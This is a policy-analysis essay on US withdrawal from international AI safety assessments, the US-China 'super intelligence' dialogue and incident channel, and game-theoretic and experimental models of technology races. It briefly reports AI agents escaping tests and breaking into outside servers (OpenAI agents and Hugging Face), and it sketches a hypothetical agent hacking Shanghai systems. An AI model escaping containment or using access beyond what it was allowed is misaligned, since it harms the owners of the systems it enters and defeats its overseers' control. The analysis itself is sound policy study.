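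TechCentral.ie describes Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, as a middle camp that wanted companies to show the government new models voluntarily. It calls Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his official Emil Michael "AI hawks", who wanted tighter limits on models like Mythos to keep them from China. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) instead groups Michael with Sacks among those wary of regulation. The two descriptions are compatible, since someone can want to keep a model from China without wanting to slow down its developer.

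*Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that by September, senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails. The risk of losing control of AI had alarmed some of them, according to 沈's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, *黃仁勳、祖克柏聯手擋監管！白宮驚爆AI內鬥* (2026). Trump was publicly calling the existential threat a hoax that month. Disbelief may therefore describe his own view much better than his government's.

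*Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department and Kratsios's office were also competing for influence. A source described Kratsios's office as "thinkers" without Commerce's regulatory powers. The White House called the story fake news.

If the report is right, the rivalry may help explain why American speeches abroad sound more dismissive than American practice at home. Kratsios or his staff spoke for the United States at the Security Council, in New Delhi and in Geneva, while Commerce and the security agencies ran the tests. But the rivalry cannot explain the American absence from the Report, because the last American nominee came from Commerce.

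These disputes were mostly about how far the American government should oversee American companies. Each camp also had a reason not to press for outside assessment. Sacks feared new rules, the hawks wanted to keep sensitive details from China, and Bessent and Wiles could get what they wanted from a domestic review. Officials who took the risks seriously therefore did not necessarily support the Report or the UN panel.

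### Similar shifts in Britain, France and the G7

Purely American causes do not easily explain why other democracies made similar changes. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute after the Paris summit, months before the United States renamed its own. Kraus notes that the British institute also said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although it had pledged in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. At their 2025 summit in Alberta, G7 leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity that never used the word "safety".

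American pressure might explain some of this. The United States helped write the G7 statement, and Britain had reasons to please the new administration. France is a better test because it changed course before Trump's re-election. In late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, about 18 months after proposing that the Act cover them. In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, a former French minister, warned that compliance costs could kill the company.

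Kraus attributes the wider shift to Trump, but also to competition between countries, industry lobbying and growing evidence that AI is useful and profitable. American companies and officials faced the same incentives, so some softening would probably have happened under another president.

But the allies mostly changed their language and their plans for regulation without abandoning shared assessment. Britain still hosts the Report's secretariat, and the European Union supported the UN panel. In September 2026 France organised a Security Council session on the misuse of AI and the risk of losing control of it, and Bengio was among the invited speakers. The causes Kraus describes help explain why governments talked less about safety, but not why the United States was the only G7 country to vote against the panel's members.

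### Does refusing an assessment keep regulation away?

Critics think the American approach is self-defeating even for a government that wants few rules. The UN panel and the Report both went ahead without American support, so withholding it mainly reduced American influence over them. A government that wants to regulate only real-world harms also needs someone to establish which harms are real. If it leaves that work to others, it will have a harder time showing that a proposed rule addresses a danger nobody has demonstrated.

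Kraus warns that if the dangers grow, governments may lack the institutions, consensus and time to respond effectively. Scott Kupor, a co-chair of the White House's AI task force, told Curi that the worst mistake would be to regulate on the basis of "a static set of knowledge". That is a good argument against rigid law, but also for an assessment that scientists update every year.

Defenders of the American position can reply that assessments are a step towards rules, and the UN's plans support this argument. According to CSIS, a UN advisory body proposed the panel and the Global Dialogue together in 2024. The dialogue was to draw on the panel's expertise and work towards a multilateral framework for governing AI. On the day of Trump's speech, Guterres asked the leading AI countries to share information on new safety risks and called for a multilateral framework to manage them. Leaders of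 more than 20 countries had just urged binding safety measures. Someone opposed to such measures therefore had reason to withhold support from the panel at the start.

The reply is strong for the UN panel, which is formally linked to a policy forum, and weaker for the Report, which is not. Even for the panel, it shows only that an assessment can lead to rules. The American vote did not stop the panel from starting work. American refusal may reduce the weight other governments give the panel's findings, but it won't prevent those who want rules from citing them.

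### Which explanations the evidence favours

The record best supports a combination of fear that shared safety work leads to costly rules and dislike of institutions that Washington cannot direct. Together, these motives explain why the administration expanded testing under its own control while withdrawing from assessments run by others. Fear of China probably strengthened both. General disbelief in AI risk is the weakest of the five explanations, though doubt about the specific risk of losing control of AI may have played a part.

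Concern for sovereignty and fear of rules would each explain a US vote against the UN panel, which belongs to an international institution and reports to a forum on governance. The evidence therefore cannot distinguish between the two motives. It also doesn't show whether officials objected to the Report's text or applied the January policy of withdrawal to another international project.

Future American choices could help distinguish these motives. The German Marshall Fund advises Europeans to present joint work to Washington as work on catastrophic risk or cybersecurity instead of AI safety, and suggests the Report's writing group as one place to do it. If the United States joined a public assessment under such a label, outside the UN, the name and the venue were probably the main obstacles. If it still refused, fear of where assessments lead would be the more likely reason.

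## Is Washington discussing AI risks with China directly instead?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold the SI Dialogue, an exchange of views on the risks and benefits of AI, and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Direct talks avoid most of what the Trump administration disliked about international assessments, since they need no new institution and neither side has to publish findings or adopt rules.

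Washington is discussing AI risks with Beijing, but the talks have not replaced the assessments that Washington stopped backing. As of 5 December, the two governments had published no joint findings on AI risks. Most public information about the talks comes from a few sentences in official statements and from remarks by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

### The Geneva talks and the nuclear agreement

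Biden's officials had also talked to China about AI, and the two governments held their first meeting on it in Geneva in May 2024. The meeting covered the risks of AI, global governance and other shared concerns, according to Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*. An American account, Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, instead says it focused on military uses.

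The two delegations were also mismatched, according to Brookings. The American team consisted of technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China's included political and foreign policy officials. Technical experts can compare how they test models only with counterparts who also test them.

The clearest result of that period was narrow but specific. Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

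After Geneva, the governments held no formal dialogue on AI for two years, as Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, points out.

### How the talks restarted

Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed the agreement on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) said the talks would be the first on AI under the Trump administration.

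Bessent led the US side because he and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, were already handling the wider negotiations with China. *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that on 16 September he said the United States was open to discussing how to avoid "shared risks", and that he expected the talks to cover both open-weight and closed models. The agenda also included trade and rare earths.

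Neither government wanted to slow AI down. The Trump administration had rejected American companies' calls for a slowdown, and that week China's foreign ministry also objected to those calls and warned against "fear-mongering".

Bessent and Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. The official Chinese report, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions AI in one sentence, only to note that the two sides discussed it. The American side proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Bessent called the meeting "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026).

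### What the September summit produced

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. At the White House he called for safeguards to keep AI "under human control", while Trump resisted curbs on the technology, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

Each government then published its own list of results. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, and Xinhua published China's list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the next day. AI is the seventh of the eight items on China's list.

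*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the American and Chinese passages on AI, which are nearly identical. Both say the countries will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a bilateral channel for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text. The word "next" suggests that both governments counted the New York talks as the first exchange.

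The American text and the Chinese list use different names for the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese list calls it AI throughout and does not mention any such agreement. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far beyond human ability, so a reader of the American text alone might think that the dialogue and the channel covered only future systems. The administration uses the term for all AI.

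The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups because the groups could keep disputes from escalating. China later called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

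### The limits Washington set

Kratsios soon wrote on X that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control", a phrase close to the one Trump had used at the UN that week.

A few days later, Trump went further and rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite the progress made with Xi (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2 October 2026). The heads of AI companies had been among those asking for common US-China safety standards. The Star's article also covered Trump's accord with six American companies.

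This rejection does not strictly contradict the September agreement, because governments can exchange views and report accidents without coordinating their safety work. But it lowers the chance that the dialogue will lead to joint tests or findings, which would require coordination.

### Bessent's plan to compare testing methods

Bessent was more ambitious in a speech in New York on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries' systems, and said they should have "no illusions" about their differences.

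This is the closest that American officials' proposals for the dialogue come to joint assessment. CAISI already tests Chinese models, but Chinese officials do not help choose the methods. As in the network of testing institutes, exchanging methods would help each side judge the other's scores but would not require either to share results.

China's response is still largely unknown. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026) reports that the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, called at the same dinner for more cooperation, including on technology, but records no reply from him on model testing.

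### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting. Trump said there that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but that the technology's harmful elements needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

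The Chinese foreign ministry's account emphasised cooperation. According to EconoTimes's summary of it, Xi asked the two countries to coordinate to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, and Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence". The ministry described no specific safety mechanism.

Bessent made the most specific claim the next day. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the interview, he also said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" and that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement.

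These statements describe different commitments. The first would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the other two might not. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word in the 2024 nuclear agreement, because someone who is only notified could count as involved. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

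Bessent's account and the Chinese one are compatible, since keeping AI under human control would include its military uses. But Bessent described an agreement about armed forces, while Xi stated a general principle. Bessent's account is best treated as one government's report of a conversation until Beijing confirms the agreement or the two sides publish a text.

The evidence for a broader agreement on safety is weaker. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported on the day of the meeting that the presidents had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but did not say what they were. Such an agreement would have been a notable change for Trump, who had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

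BigGo Finance also reported that the two sides had agreed to maintain their trade truce, but the Reuters story carried by AsiaOne said the truce's fate would probably be left to a later meeting. The phrase "minimum guardrails" does not appear in Bessent's remarks or in the Chinese account as reported, and it may be a loose description of the military understanding.

### The November exchange and the missing definition

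Trump and Xi discussed AI in November, but neither government appears to have announced a meeting of the SI Dialogue that month. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, still described the exchange as set for November. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so officials may count their discussions there as the promised exchange. They may also have met privately, but if so, they have not said who attended or whether anyone compared testing methods.

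The governments have not publicly defined "incident" either. The White House fact sheet does not define it, and Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The American proposal in New York concerned threats to national security, and in November Bessent spoke of "serious incidents". Neither phrase makes clear whether officials would have to report, for example, an AI agent that escaped a test but did no damage.

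It is also unclear whether the channel is operating yet. On 10 November, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish, and neither government seems to have announced its opening since. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What an incident channel can convey

Suppose an AI agent at an American company escapes a test and breaks into servers in Shanghai, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. The governments have published no procedure, but a working channel would probably involve these steps:

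1. The company or an American agency notices the break-in and traces it to the agent.
2. American officials decide whether the event is serious enough to report.
3. They tell Chinese officials what happened, when it happened and which systems the agent reached, and say that nobody ordered it.
4. Chinese officials check the message against their own records and decide whether to believe it.
5. The two sides exchange the technical details they need to stop the agent and repair the damage.

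The third step could prevent a crisis. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has warned that governments which deeply distrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. A message that arrives before the victim finds the break-in would be fairly persuasive evidence that it wasn't deliberate, because a deliberate attacker would have little reason to send one.

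But China would not learn from the message how likely the company's next model is to escape, whether other developers' models could do the same, or whether the company's fixes will hold. Answering those questions requires an assessment. Scientists have to combine the report of one incident with reports of many others, test results and studies, judge how strong each piece of evidence is, and estimate what may happen next.

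Such reports would also be a poor guide to how often AI goes wrong. A year without reports could mean that there were no incidents, that nobody noticed them, or that officials preferred not to admit them to a rival. A government is most likely to report an accident that the other side would have discovered anyway.

For some risks, evidence is needed before an incident occurs. Tsinghua CISS also describes a concern that AI could give small groups or individuals biological capabilities once restricted to advanced state laboratories. Testers can look for this danger before anyone attempts an attack by measuring how much a model helps untrained people. A worrying test result is not an incident in the ordinary sense, so officials could withhold it without breaking the September agreement. If the definition of an incident covered near misses and dangerous test results, the channel could supply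 evidence that an assessment needs.

Berkowitz reports that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The comparison fits the channel's purpose of stopping a misunderstanding from turning into a conflict. Washington and Moscow used their hotline to explain themselves in a crisis, but they relied on satellites and other intelligence to count each other's missiles.

Abiri also points out that notification helps only after something has gone wrong. The commentary in Caixin proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Such requirements would be a form of governance, which Kratsios wants to keep out of international talks, although a requirement to test would also produce evidence for an assessment.

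### Speed and candour

Supporters of two-party talks can point to how quickly these moved. The United States proposed an alert system on 20 September, and within a week both governments had agreed to set up a channel. The UN General Assembly took more than five months to appoint its panel after creating it. Two governments also have fewer interests to reconcile than 193, and American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models.

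This speed depends on relations between the two presidents, as the two-year gap after Geneva shows. The two sides also moved faster by leaving out the hard parts, such as defining the incidents they agreed to report. The UN panel has been slower, but it has published a report that anyone can read.

Private talks may also be more candid. Officials can admit an accident or discuss a classified test without defending it in public, and both governments have information about AI that a public panel cannot obtain. Xiao, the deputy director of Tsinghua's centre, argues that sustained dialogue is a strategic necessity because the risks of frontier models cross borders. Dialogue would not end the competition, but it could build technical confidence and keep the rivalry from causing a crisis. Xiao also thinks the two countries are starting to agree that safety matters. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang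 Wenfeng, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu AI (Z.ai), have recently spoken in public about safety evaluation and responsible deployment.

However, governments find it hardest to be candid about the risks where candour would be most useful. A government that admits its model is very good at finding software flaws also tells its rival about a possible weapon. The day after Shenzhen, Bessent said that keeping America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reports. Officials who see each other's models as threats have good reason to hide what their own can do. The governments publish so little about the talks that outsiders cannot tell how open they have been with each other.

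### Missing evidence and missing countries

In two-party talks, each side brings its own evidence and no neutral party checks it, so Beijing would have the same reasons to doubt CAISI's findings about Chinese models as it has now. The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel handle this problem better because scientists from the United States, China and many other countries examine the evidence and publish their reasoning.

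The choice of negotiators makes the problem worse. Bessent, Greer and He are economic officials, and neither government has published a list of technical experts taking part. Brookings includes who should take part among the questions the two sides need to settle, along with how to handle open-source models, whether China should have access to American models, and how the dialogue relates to export controls on AI chips.

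When the same officials negotiate over AI risks, tariffs and rare earths, either side could withhold information about a danger to win trade concessions, or suspend the talks over an unrelated dispute. Neither has visibly happened. The Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but the presidents still discussed AI there.

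Other countries are not part of the dialogue, although their citizens use American and Chinese models and could be harmed by an incident. The September agreement does not say that either government would warn a third country if an AI agent attacked its hospitals or banks. Other governments also receive no findings to examine, so even a frank understanding between Washington and Beijing would not give them a shared baseline.

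In July Xi called for shared international rules and technical standards, and China has proposed a new international organisation for AI, so Beijing presents its talks with Washington as one part of a wider effort. But Kratsios's warning suggests that the Trump administration would resist expanding the talks.

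## What should happen to cooperation when one rival discounts the evidence?

The United States gives international AI assessments little public weight, and its talks with Beijing do not require either government to accept the other's evidence. A government discounts an assessment when it gives the findings less weight than it would if it fully trusted the authors. Scholars have studied the effects of such doubt mainly in trade and environmental policy, and some have modeled races to develop dangerous technologies.

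This research suggests that cooperation can break down suddenly. A government that half believes a warning may act as though it had never read it, and a rival that fully believes the warning may then stop holding back too. The doubting government's own evidence can partly restore cooperation. In some models, sharing information can make a race more dangerous, depending on what the information is about.

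### Keohane's argument about information

In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane tried to explain why self-interested governments build international institutions and often follow their rules. American economic dominance had declined since the 1950s, and one theory implied that cooperation on trade and money would collapse with it. Keohane thought cooperation could continue because institutions are useful to governments even when no dominant power enforces the rules.

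Keohane started from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that two parties can bargain their way to an efficient result without an authority over them. If soot from a paint factory dirties a laundry's washing, for example, the laundry can pay the factory to clean up. This works if the law settles who is liable, both sides have perfect information and bargaining costs nothing. World politics meets none of these conditions, so governments can miss agreements that would have benefited them. Institutions supply part of what is missing, and Keohane considered information the most important part.

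Keohane compared the problem to buying a used car. A buyer who can't tell a good car from a bad one has reason to distrust every seller, including the honest ones, so some good cars go unsold. Similarly, a government that knows less than its negotiating partner fears deception and turns down agreements that would have benefited it. More talking doesn't necessarily help, since dishonest sellers can talk a lot too. A source that both sides trust does help, and he thought the secretariats of international organisations could provide "unbiased information" to all members more or less equally.

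Other governments cannot tell how committed a secretive government is, so they value any agreement with it less. Keohane pointed out that an open government can more easily convince others that it means what it says, although American officials often complained that leaks put them at a disadvantage. By that reasoning, not publishing its framework for testing frontier models makes the United States less credible.

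Keohane also argued that institutions are easier to maintain than to create, because existing ones produce information and contacts that make further agreements easier. An assessment might therefore continue after a powerful founder withdraws.

The argument has limits when applied to AI. Keohane mainly studied advanced market economies that traded heavily with each other, many of them military allies. The United States and China share an interest in avoiding an AI disaster, but each sees the other's models as a possible weapon. Keohane also had in mind mostly information about other governments, such as their intentions and whether they keep their promises, while an AI assessment is mostly about the danger itself. Two rivals deciding whether to hold back need both kinds of information, and a government that discounts an assessment can damage both.

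### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Some assessments influence policy much more than others. Mitchell, Clark and colleagues (2006), in *Global Environmental Assessments*, compared scientific assessments of environmental problems to find out why. The contributors found that influence depends on three qualities, according to a summary of the book that Mitchell edited with William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson:

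- **Salience:** the assessment bears on a decision the user has to make.
- **Credibility:** the user believes the science.
- **Legitimacy:** the user thinks the process was fair and took its interests into account.

Each user judges these qualities for itself, so a report can have all three in one country and lack one in another. For instance, CAISI's security findings about DeepSeek's models were potentially credible in Beijing because Chinese engineers could check many of them, but Lutnick's triumphant presentation made them much less legitimate there.

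The United States objected to the UN scientific panel mainly over legitimacy, not the science. Better evidence would probably not have changed the American vote, although a different process might have.

The finding comes from environmental policy, where researchers publish most of the relevant evidence. Much of the best evidence about frontier models belongs to companies or is classified, so readers of an AI assessment have to take more on trust. This probably makes legitimacy and credibility harder to separate, because readers who cannot check the evidence have to judge it by the process that produced it.

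### An illustration with two states

An example with invented numbers shows how discounting the evidence can change a government's behaviour. Two states each choose whether to race to develop a powerful technology or hold back. They don't know whether the technology is dangerous. If it is and either state races, disaster follows and both lose 100. Each state estimates the probability, *p*, that racing leads to disaster. A state that races alone gains 10. A state that holds back alone loses a further 20 because its rival has pulled ahead.

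The table gives the average result for a state, depending on what it and its rival do.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 0 | −20 − 100*p* |
| **State races** | 10 − 100*p* | −100*p* |

If the rival restrains itself, racing changes a state's payoff by 10 − 100*p*, so restraint is at least as good when *p* is 10% or more. If the rival races, racing is always better by 20, because the risk of disaster is the same either way.

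Both states begin with an estimate of 5%, so both race. Each expects to lose 5 on average, although neither would have lost anything if both had held back.

Scientists then publish a report with a likelihood ratio of 4, which means its findings are four times as likely if the technology is dangerous as if it is safe. Under Bayes' rule, a reader multiplies the old odds by this ratio. An estimate of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, becomes odds of 4 to 19, which is a probability of 4/23, or about 17.4%. A state that trusts the report now has an estimate well above the 10% line and will restrain itself if it expects its rival to do the same.

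If the other state gives the report half weight, one way to represent this is to raise the likelihood ratio to the power of the weight, so a ratio of 4 becomes √4, or 2. The doubting state's odds then rise only to 2 to 19, and its estimate to 9.5%, so it still races.

The report nearly doubles this state's estimate but does not change its behavior. For the estimate to reach 10%, the ratio would have to be about 2.11, which requires a weight of about 0.54. Restraint is therefore impossible at a weight of 0.50 but becomes possible at about 0.54.

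The result is this sensitive to discounting partly because, with these numbers, the doubting state is close to the threshold. Discounting would matter less if the evidence were stronger. A report with a ratio of 16 would raise the estimate of a state that gave it half weight to 17.4%. Discounting does the most harm when the evidence is suggestive but not overwhelming, which roughly describes the research on loss of control.

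The doubting state also gains very little from racing alone, which by its own estimate is worth about half a point more than mutual restraint. But if its rival expects this and races too, the doubting state expects to lose 9.5 points. Even on its own view of the risk, it would have been better off if both states could have committed to restraint.

### Public doubt and private belief

The state that trusts the report has a further problem, because it has to guess what its rival will do. Let *q* be its confidence that the rival will restrain itself. Restraint is the better choice when

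*q* ≥ 20 / (10 + 100*p*).

With *p* at 17.4%, the trusting state needs to be about 73% confident that its rival will cooperate before it will cooperate itself. If the rival publicly dismisses the report, the trusting state may well be less confident than that, and it will then race even though it fully believes the warning.

Cooperation can fail even when both governments privately believe the report. Suppose both estimate the danger at 17.4%, but the leader of one calls it a hoax. The other government cannot see the private estimate. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that the leader means it and will race, it can be at most 70% confident that its rival will hold back, so it races. If officials in the leader's own government foresee this, they will race too. Each side then expects to lose 17.4, even though neither has misjudged the technology.

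The US government sent similarly mixed signals in September 2026, when Trump publicly dismissed the existential threat while his officials were reportedly planning guardrails. A foreign government trying to predict American behaviour would have had to decide which signal to believe.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people in a race respond more to their rival than to the size of the risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

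The researchers compared the 60% and 90% versions, as planned, and found no significant difference in how often people chose the unsafe option. Across 338 participants, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. People who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so the results need repeating. Also, a reckless player in the game endangered only themselves, whereas a disaster in the illustration harms both rivals.

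### What national evidence can repair

A state that discounts an international report may still believe its own scientists. Suppose its own tests produce fairly weak independent evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Combined with the half-weighted report, this gives a ratio of 3 and raises the state's estimate to 13.6%, which is above the threshold.

| What the state relies on | Combined ratio | Estimate of *p* | Confidence it needs in its rival |
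|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 1 | 5.0% | Races whatever it expects |
| Report at half weight | 2 | 9.5% | Races whatever it expects |
| Report at half weight and its own evidence | 3 | 13.6% | 85% |
| Report at full weight | 4 | 17.4% | 73% |

The national evidence has to be independent of the report's evidence. If the state's scientists mostly reread the studies behind the report, multiplying the two ratios counts the same evidence twice. New tests of unreleased models, like those CAISI runs, are better candidates for independent evidence because the report was written without their results.

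The doubting state's tests raise its own estimate to 13.6%, but if it keeps them secret, its rival may still assume 9.5% and race. Governments therefore have a reason to publish at least the conclusions of their tests, even when they have good grounds to keep the details classified. The doubting state would still need 85% confidence in its rival, more than the trusting state needs, so it would be the first to stop cooperating if relations worsened.

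The illustration leaves out a lot. The states choose only once, so neither can punish the other later or build a record of good behaviour. They are equally strong, and they can only race or restrain themselves. The example also assumes that the report is sound. If the report were biased, giving it half weight could be correct, and the trusting state would be mistaken.

### Published models of the same choice

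*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar choice in more detail. Two states either race towards an AI far beyond human ability or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The results depend on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains, how uncertain the technology is and how much harm a loss of control would cause.

When that cost seems low, both states race, and the pressure to race is strongest when they are nearly level. When it seems very high, both pause. In between, under some conditions each state would pause if it trusted the other to do so, as in the illustration once both estimates pass 10%. Under others, the leader pauses but the laggard keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

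Roussel and colleagues stress that governments act on the harm they perceive from losing control, not necessarily the true harm. They cite expert statements and opinion polls as signs that the perceived harm is rising. But two of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing such systems, and public concern doesn't necessarily change what governments believe. Their model also assigns both states the same harm from losing control, so it doesn't cover a rival that disputes the evidence.

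*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, a catastrophe that would hit every competitor cancels out when each one decides whether to move first, so even a very large danger fails to deter them. The same thing happens in the illustration if the rival races, because 100*p* appears in both of the state's options and does not affect its choice. The danger affects the state's choice only if it thinks its own restraint could prevent the disaster. A more alarming assessment would therefore have little effect on a government that is already sure its rival will race.

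### Experiments with uncertain thresholds

Even a warning that everyone trusts can fail because it is vague. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with 500 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each group had to buy enough poker chips to avoid a disaster, much as countries might cut emissions to avoid a climate tipping point.

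Each player had €11 to spend on chips and a separate €20 that they could not spend. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group fell short of the threshold, each player lost €15. Before buying chips, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

The threshold was exactly 150 chips in one version. In the other four, the computer drew it at random from a range centred on 150, after the players had chosen. The width of the range determines whether selfish players should cooperate. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 but loses the €0.05 it would have returned, for a net gain of €0.95. If the group is aiming for the top of the range, one missing chip raises the chance of disaster by 1 divided by the width of the range, which costs the player an average of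 €15 divided by that width. Holding back is therefore profitable when the range is wider than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. For this reason, Barrett and Dannenberg expected cooperation to work for the 10-chip range and fail for the 20-chip range.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
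| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

The results fit the prediction well. In the 145 to 155 version, all but six groups were certain to avoid disaster, and those six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. In the 140 to 160 version, no group avoided it. The fall in kept pledges also matters for diplomacy because it suggests that promises become less reliable when the science is vague. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be seems much less harmful than uncertainty about where the threshold lies, as the pair found in an earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012).

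Uncertainty about AI risk is probably still so large that an assessment could reduce it considerably without changing what governments do. Bengio and colleagues write that progress by 2030 could level off near current capabilities or speed up dramatically, and that test results cannot reliably predict how risky a model will be in use.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a later experiment on whether better information can rescue cooperation once a game is under way. The 240 participants, recruited at the University of Western Australia, played ten rounds in groups of six. Each player started with $40, and if a group missed the threshold, its players lost 90% of their remaining money.

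Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range, either to between $84 and $156 or to between $108 and $132. The warning with the wider range had little effect. Groups that received the narrower range gave as much as those that had known the threshold from the start.

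With a threshold of $120, 70% of the groups with the narrow warning would have escaped disaster, compared with 30% of those with no warning. That difference was not statistically significant with only ten groups of each kind, although the rise in contributions was. Precise information can apparently help even when it comes late, but it doesn't guarantee success.

Hurlstone and colleagues also describe an earlier game in which software forced three rich players to give nothing in the opening rounds while three poor players gave the maximum. Groups were much more likely to avoid disaster if players could later announce how much they planned to give, because the rich could signal they would make up the difference. Public statements by the strongest players may therefore matter as much as the evidence.

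All of these experiments leave out distrust of the source. The players had no reason to doubt the experimenter, so everyone in a group worked from the same range and no one thought the warning was exaggerated. The games also add contributions together, so generous players can make up for selfish ones. But a single developer that loses control of a model could cause a disaster even if every other developer showed restraint.

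### Models in which information increases danger

The experiments suggest that better information helps cooperation, but an early model of an AI race implies nearly the opposite. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster.

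Take two teams that consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and let μ be 2. The formulas then give these risks of disaster:

- 0% if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own
- 33% if each team knows only its own capability
- 42% if everyone knows everyone's capability

A team that doesn't know how strong either side is has an even chance of winning and gains too little from cutting safety to make it worthwhile. If it knows it is weak, it has a reason to gamble by cutting safety. When both teams know each other's strength, the danger comes from close races, because the leader has to cut safety to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

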